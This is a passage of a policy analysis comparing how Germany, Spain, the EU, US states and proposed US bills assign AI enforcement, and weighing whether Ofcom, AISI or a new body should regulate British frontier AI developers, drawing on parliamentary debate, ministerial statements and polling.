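National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on products. Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, post, energy networks and railways. It has also coordinated German enforcement of the Digital Services Act since 2024, so it is the closest foreign equivalent to Ofcom. Ministers wanted to avoid building another authority and to concentrate AI expertise in one place. Under the government's bill, the financial regulator would still supervise AI in finance, and existing product safety bodies would keep responsibility for machinery and medical devices. The Bundesnetzagentur would supervise most other AI covered by the rules and run a centre of expertise to help the other regulators.

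Germany turned to an existing regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, but still missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming national authorities. Its governing coalition had collapsed in November 2024, and the next government's cabinet did not approve a bill until February 2026. While it waited for legislation, the Bundesnetzagentur opened an advice desk for companies in July 2025, much as Ofcom began preparing to regulate online safety before it had the powers to do so.

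Spain instead created a new agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. Ministers wanted the country to be the first in the EU with such an agency. They adopted its statute in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force, and it opened in A Coruña in June 2024. But it had little to enforce at first. Nine months after the agency opened, the cabinet was still approving a draft law on the penalties for breaking the AI Act.

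Spain's new agency opened before Germany's existing regulator had been given the job. German politics explains much of the difference. Spain gained little from opening first, because EU law decides when most of the duties begin. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Neither regulator could therefore have enforced those rules by December 2026, and it is too early to compare how well they enforce them.

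Germany's choice supports the idea that a communications regulator can manage point-of-use regulation, but it isn't evidence that one could judge a frontier model. When a company offers a product built on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises both the product and the model. The AI Office in Brussels therefore supervises ChatGPT, while the Bundesnetzagentur mostly supervises companies that build on somebody else's model or use a smaller one.

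### Three bills in the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026, each of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. No American federal law regulates frontier developers in the way these bills would. The department already contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI.

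| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Every advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block them |

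The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in turning a testing body into a regulator. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight over AI research. Parliament would be doing something similar if it turned AISI into a regulator. But American developers could respond by withholding a model from Britain more easily than they could withdraw from the United States.

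The other two bills would rely on outside organisations for testing, so the government would have to hire fewer engineers. The Commerce Department would still need staff to decide which organisations were competent. Under the MONITOR Act, a shortage of testers could also delay every release, as a shortage of inspectors delayed high-rise building in England.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the bill's biggest problem. Starting the emergency power before the other rules is still a good idea, and Britain could do the same with any regulator.

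### Whether existing bodies started sooner

The table counts calendar months, as for the British regulators.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Law | First duty it could enforce | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Existing emergency office and attorney general | September 2025 | January 2026 | 4 |
| New York | New office in the financial regulator, with the attorney general | December 2025, final text March 2026 | January 2027 | 13, or 10 from the final text |
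| EU | New unit in the Commission | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 |

California was easily the fastest. It used its existing bodies largely as they were, and its law took effect 94 days after the governor signed it. This lends some support to the estimate that a British regulator could begin taking incident reports within a few months of an Act that defined them. But California's simple duties, which companies could meet by publishing and sending documents, contributed at least as much to its speed as its use of existing bodies.

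Legislators also chose all three start dates in advance, so the dates mainly reflect how much notice they wanted to give companies. The AI Office existed for 31 months before it could enforce any duty on a model developer, and nothing suggests that it needed all of that time to prepare. New York's date may have been closer to the earliest its office could manage, since the office made its first full-time hire just over three months before.

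There is also no free-standing frontier regulator to compare with these bodies, so the three cases can't show that a new body would have been slower. They show only that an existing institution can start quickly when its duties are simple. The one comparison between a new agency and an existing regulator, in Spain and Germany, weakly suggests that a new agency can start faster.

### What limits the comparison with Britain

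Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the state's attorney general can sue them where they have offices, staff and money. A British regulator would often deal with a foreign company's local subsidiary, while the company's engineers and unreleased models were abroad. New York's position is a little closer to Britain's, because its law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. But New York is also in the United States, so its courts can enforce a judgment against a Californian company much more easily than a British court could.

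The two states face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, Spangler reports. Britain would not face that kind of lawsuit, since no higher government can overturn an Act of Parliament. The US government could pressure Britain in other ways, as it did in September 2026 when it asked developers to withhold models from AISI.

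The EU is in a stronger position than Britain because a developer that left would lose about 450 million potential users, against fewer than 70 million in Britain. Even so, the Commission began with questions and what one of its officials called a "constructive dialogue". Ofcom or a new British body would probably have to be at least as cautious about threatening a ban, but it could start with more technical help than the EU's AI Office has, provided Parliament let AISI share its work.

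The jurisdictions differ most in the duties they give their regulators. In New York and California, regulators handle published frameworks and incident reports, which requires lawyers and compliance staff. Ofcom has many of both. Neither state expects its regulator to tell a developer that its tests were too easy. The AI Office may have to, but by late November 2026 it had not publicly challenged a company's safety evidence with a model evaluation of its own. No foreign body had yet shown that an institution built for another purpose could judge whether a developer's tests are adequate, which is the part of the job that most worries critics of choosing Ofcom.

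## What committees, ministers, companies and the public have said

British politicians have mostly argued over whether frontier AI needs binding rules. Fewer have said which body should enforce them, and some of those meant a regulator for every use of AI, which would have a much bigger job than one supervising a handful of developers.

### Calls for a new regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a new regulator on 14 September 2026. It had opened its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It said that many regulators deal with some of the harms AI causes but nobody coordinates their work, so some people are harmed and get no redress.

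The committee made 20 recommendations, and ministers had two months to answer them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee wants to require due diligence from both AI developers and the firms that deploy their systems, and to ban AI that infers people's emotions. The new body would regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

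The committee's reasons only partly support its choice of institution. Parliament could fill gaps in the law by giving more powers to Ofcom or the Information Commissioner's Office, and a coordinating body could deal with the lack of coordination. The committee's regulator would also do far more than oversee frontier developers. The committee's examples of harm include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline and facial recognition in public places. A regulator with that remit would receive many individual complaints, but none about a dangerous ability that a test failed to find. It could neglect frontier models for the same reasons that Ofcom might.

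In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, made a proposal closer to frontier oversight. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praises AISI's technical ability but says its work depends on companies' cooperation and is disconnected from regulatory action. This criticism is fair, but any enforcer with the right powers and legal access to AISI's findings could fix the problem, so the case for a dedicated regulator has to rest on something else, such as its focus on AI.

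In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended five approaches that it thinks would work best together:

- targeted laws and regulation for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

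In its summary, the committee explains which powers Britain lacks but does not name a body to hold them. It says the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what level of risk is acceptable. That would still leave room for a regulator, since ministers could set the threshold and an independent body could judge whether a particular model met it. The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI depends on, which is a reason to keep AISI out of enforcement.

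Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a new AI Authority that would leave enforcement with existing regulators. Under a private member's bill he first introduced in 2023, the Authority would make sure that those regulators took account of AI, keep their approaches consistent and look for gaps between their responsibilities. This would help when an AI product concerns several regulators at once. But no regulator has general responsibility for frontier models, and the Authority could do little about that until Parliament assigned that responsibility.

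### The Lords debate of June 2026

Holmes argued for a cross-sector AI bill in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026. Most of the other speakers had about two minutes each, so they gave their reasons briefly. The table lists the main positions recorded in Hansard (2026).

| Peer | Party or group | What the peer wanted | Body preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Harper | Conservative | A short law making regulators apply common principles | Existing regulators |
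| Lord Markham | Conservative | Each regulator to handle AI in its own field | Existing regulators |
| Lord Black of Brentwood | Conservative | Proper enforcement of competition and copyright law, as a start | The CMA, for competition |
| Lord Young of Acton | Conservative | Shared rules agreed with the United States and other trading partners | No cross-sector regulator |
| Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd | Crossbench | One set of principles, adjusted for each sector | Preferably a single regulator |
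| Lord Tarassenko | Crossbench | Independence for AISI, guaranteed by law | AISI as a statutory adviser |
| Baroness Harding of Winscombe | Conservative | A commission to examine the moral and economic issues first | None named |
| Lord Watson of Invergowrie | Labour | Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models | None named |

The peers who disagreed about a single regulator were mostly talking about AI in general. Markham thought it impossible for one regulator to cover business, health, education, defence and the media. That is a good objection to a regulator for the whole economy, but it hardly applies to one that supervises five developers. Thomas's argument for a single regulator also hardly applies to supervising developers. It drew on the legal profession, where confidentiality, bias and automated decisions raise the same questions as elsewhere, and those questions are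 mostly about how people use AI.

Harper also warned against repeating the Online Safety Act and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time". Harper proposed a short bill giving existing regulators a duty, but a short bill could also create a new body.

Tarassenko worried that a future government that disliked AI regulation could close AISI or change its purpose overnight, because no law protects it. Tarassenko had drafted a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but it did not win a place in the ballot for debating time. AISI would test advanced models before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. It might eventually advise on whether Britain should ban an AI system that another AI had designed. Ministers would act on that advice, if necessary with "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act of Parliament through secondary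 legislation.

This would give AISI's work a legal basis without giving AISI enforcement powers, so companies would have somewhat less reason to fear it. But ministers, who are also trying to attract investment in AI, would decide whether to ban a product. As Tarassenko described it, the bill would protect AISI better against a hostile minister than against a company that refused to hand over a model.

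Watson spoke as one of more than 100 parliamentarians who have joined a campaign by ControlAI, a group that warns about superintelligence. They call for binding regulation of the most powerful models but not for a particular regulator, so a supporter could prefer Ofcom, a new body or AISI.

### Ministers, Ofcom and the companies

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said ministers wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use because regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors. In January 2026 ministers had written to 19 regulators asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. Narayan had taken the same general position in a written answer to MPs in April.

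These are reasons for leaving AI products with existing regulators, and ministers have not applied them to models. Holmes asked Lloyd what happens in a field with no competent regulator, which is the case for frontier developers. Ministers have come closest to stating a preference in Narayan's letter to Liam Byrne that September. In it, Narayan promised to examine how "our existing institutions" need to respond as AI develops, but did not rule out any options.

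In evidence recorded in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said online safety had "totally transformed" the organisation in three years. He said it had grown from a regulator of telecoms competition and broadcasting standards into a "multiregulator". It had added 450 people for online safety. Cheshire thought Ofcom was about the right size, and still much smaller than the Financial Conduct Authority, but said it would need more resources, particularly to enforce a ban on social media for children.

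Cheshire was describing online safety, but both sides of the argument about frontier AI can cite the description. Ofcom has absorbed a very large new duty and expects to absorb another, but three years after the Act passed it was still reviewing how to organise its online safety work. If Parliament gave it frontier AI in the next year or two, Ofcom would have to set up that work while learning to enforce the social media ban.

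The frontier companies have answered more questions about safety than about regulators. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs also asked them how they work with AISI.

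The best evidence of which institution large technology companies want as the regulator is older and fairly weak. In 2019 they were generally indifferent about who regulated online harms, and some AI companies contributed to the Tony Blair Institute paper that favoured starting with existing regulators.

Young told peers that companies already have a commercial incentive to put safety first, and cited Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to AISI for testing. Watson, by contrast, warned that although Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do, a company more interested in profit might release such a model. Three months after the debate, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. That weakens Young's example, even if pressure from Washington was partly responsible for the decision.

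### The argument that a law would cost Britain access

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the government's most direct case against a frontier law in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reported that Reynolds feared a legal step could leave Britain without access to the best models, which would make compulsory independent testing counter-productive. Reynolds also argued that no country could pass such a law on its own, because much of the race is between the United States and China, and that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away.

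Reynolds is right that Britain depends on foreign developers and that no British law can govern the whole race. But the claim that one country cannot legislate alone is too strong. California, New York and the EU have each passed laws that impose some duties, although it is unclear how far Britain could go with its smaller market.

Narayan had made a more careful version of the argument to MPs on 8 July, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). To Narayan's knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release. Britain was also the only other country that could evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. It had gained this access by building a capable institute that companies wanted to work with. Narayan did not rule out a statutory footing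 for AISI, but wanted anyone proposing a change to show that it would improve access.

Early access to models has practical value. Lloyd told peers that AISI had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. But Narayan called Britain's ability to get these models "very tenuous". Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated the models quite fully. Both could be true, since a good evaluation of an early version can miss a change the company makes just before launch.

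Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is legally correct, and Britain already does this for imported cars and medicines. Those terms would not cover a model that a developer never offers in Britain, though, and Byrne's committee accepts that most leading developers are outside the country's jurisdiction. His reply also does not address Reynolds's worry that companies will respond to Parliament's terms by not selling in Britain.

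There is a little evidence on whether they would do so. The day before the Lords debate, Google announced that it would give publishers more control over the use of their work worldwide, after the CMA imposed rules on its search business. Black argued that this showed large technology companies "will not flee" from proportionate regulation. Black chairs the News Media Association, whose members benefit from those rules, but the example is still useful because an existing British regulator imposed a duty on a frontier developer, which then did more than the duty required. It is an easier case than frontier AI, because Google earns a lot from British searches and letting publishers opt out does not require it to hand over an unreleased model.

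The research that Smith cites against the cyber security bill also suggests that the effect could be modest. Companies delayed or withheld only 4 more releases in every 100 in the EU than in Britain, although the EU regulated technology much more heavily. The gap may understate the risk to Britain, because a company has more to lose by leaving the EU. The count also gives every release equal weight, although losing one leading model for six months could matter more than losing ten minor ones.

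Reynolds and the committee both want AI to help the economy grow. The committee, drawing on OECD estimates, thinks AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Reynolds fears that businesses would miss this growth if they could not buy the best models, while the committee thinks businesses will not adopt models that people don't trust. Neither has shown how much businesses' adoption of AI depends on regulation.

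### Whether the risk comes from the regulator or its duties

The argument about access covers two separate losses. Reynolds mainly described the risk that British customers could lose a product. According to the Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials also fear that creating a new regulator would lead to AISI losing its chance to test models early. One loss can happen without the other. In September, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 widely but did not give AISI Mythos 5.1.

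Suppose developers release ten important models a year and voluntarily give AISI eight of them. A law then requires them to submit every model they sell in Britain, and they respond by keeping one off the British market. AISI would see nine models, but British customers would have nine to choose from instead of ten. If developers kept three off the market, AISI would see seven, and Britain would have both less testing and less choice. In this example, the law improves testing as long as developers withhold fewer models from Britain than the two they currently withhold from AISI, though a minister who cares mostly about access to products might still reject it.

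Developers' reasons for withholding a model would depend mainly on what the law required of them.

| Duty | Likely effect on sales in Britain | Likely effect on AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Small, because California already requires similar reports | Small, if AISI's private findings stay private |
| Submit models for testing before release | Larger, especially if Washington objects | Better for models sold in Britain, worse for those withheld |
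| Obey orders to delay or stop a release | Potentially the largest | Worse, if AISI's findings can trigger an order |

These are judgements, but they would be much the same whether Ofcom or a new body enforced the duties, so choosing an existing regulator would not avoid the access argument. A developer unwilling to hand over an unreleased model would be no happier to hand it to Ofcom. The officials' reported fear is about a new regulator, but AISI would face the same problem if Ofcom had the same powers and the same access to AISI's findings.

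The choice of institution would affect access in two cases. Turning AISI into the regulator would probably do the most damage to companies' voluntary cooperation. Choosing Ofcom would affect access because of its reputation in the United States, where its enforcement of the Online Safety Act has already led to a lawsuit and a warning from a senior official. An American government looking for a reason to object might find one sooner if Ofcom ran the regime. A new body would start without that history, though it would probably begin to develop a similar reputation the first time it delayed an American product.

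AISI missed out on access to two Anthropic models in a month when Britain had no frontier AI law or regulator, so doing nothing has not kept access secure either. Reynolds's argument is a good reason to start with duties that companies already meet elsewhere, such as incident reporting, and to negotiate with Washington before adding compulsory testing.

### What the polls asked

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords in June that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. He attributed the figure to the Ada Lovelace Institute but did not give the poll's date, sample size or question wording. The institute campaigns for a dedicated regulator, which makes the exact wording more important, though it does not make the polling wrong.

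Support that high is good evidence that people want somebody to enforce rules on AI, but it does not show which body they would choose. Ofcom is an independent regulator with enforcement powers, so people could have answered yes whether they wanted Ofcom, wanted a new body, or had never thought about the difference. The description of the result also refers to AI in general rather than frontier AI, and many people would have been thinking of deepfakes or job applications when they answered.

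Clement-Jones also reported that 48% of the public reject lighter rules as a way of keeping pace with other countries. This finding is closer to the dispute with Reynolds because the question raises a possible drawback of strict rules, and support for them looks much less overwhelming when people have to consider one. Some of the remaining 52% may have had no opinion rather than wanting lighter rules. Neither result shows what people would think if a law meant losing access to a leading model.

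Clement-Jones cited no poll that asked people to choose between a new regulator and an existing one. Most people who answered the government's 2019 consultation question about online harms preferred a new body, but they had chosen to respond, so they were not a representative sample. A fair poll on frontier AI would have to explain what Ofcom already does and roughly how long each option would take. Many people would be new to the choice, so small changes in the explanation could easily change the result.
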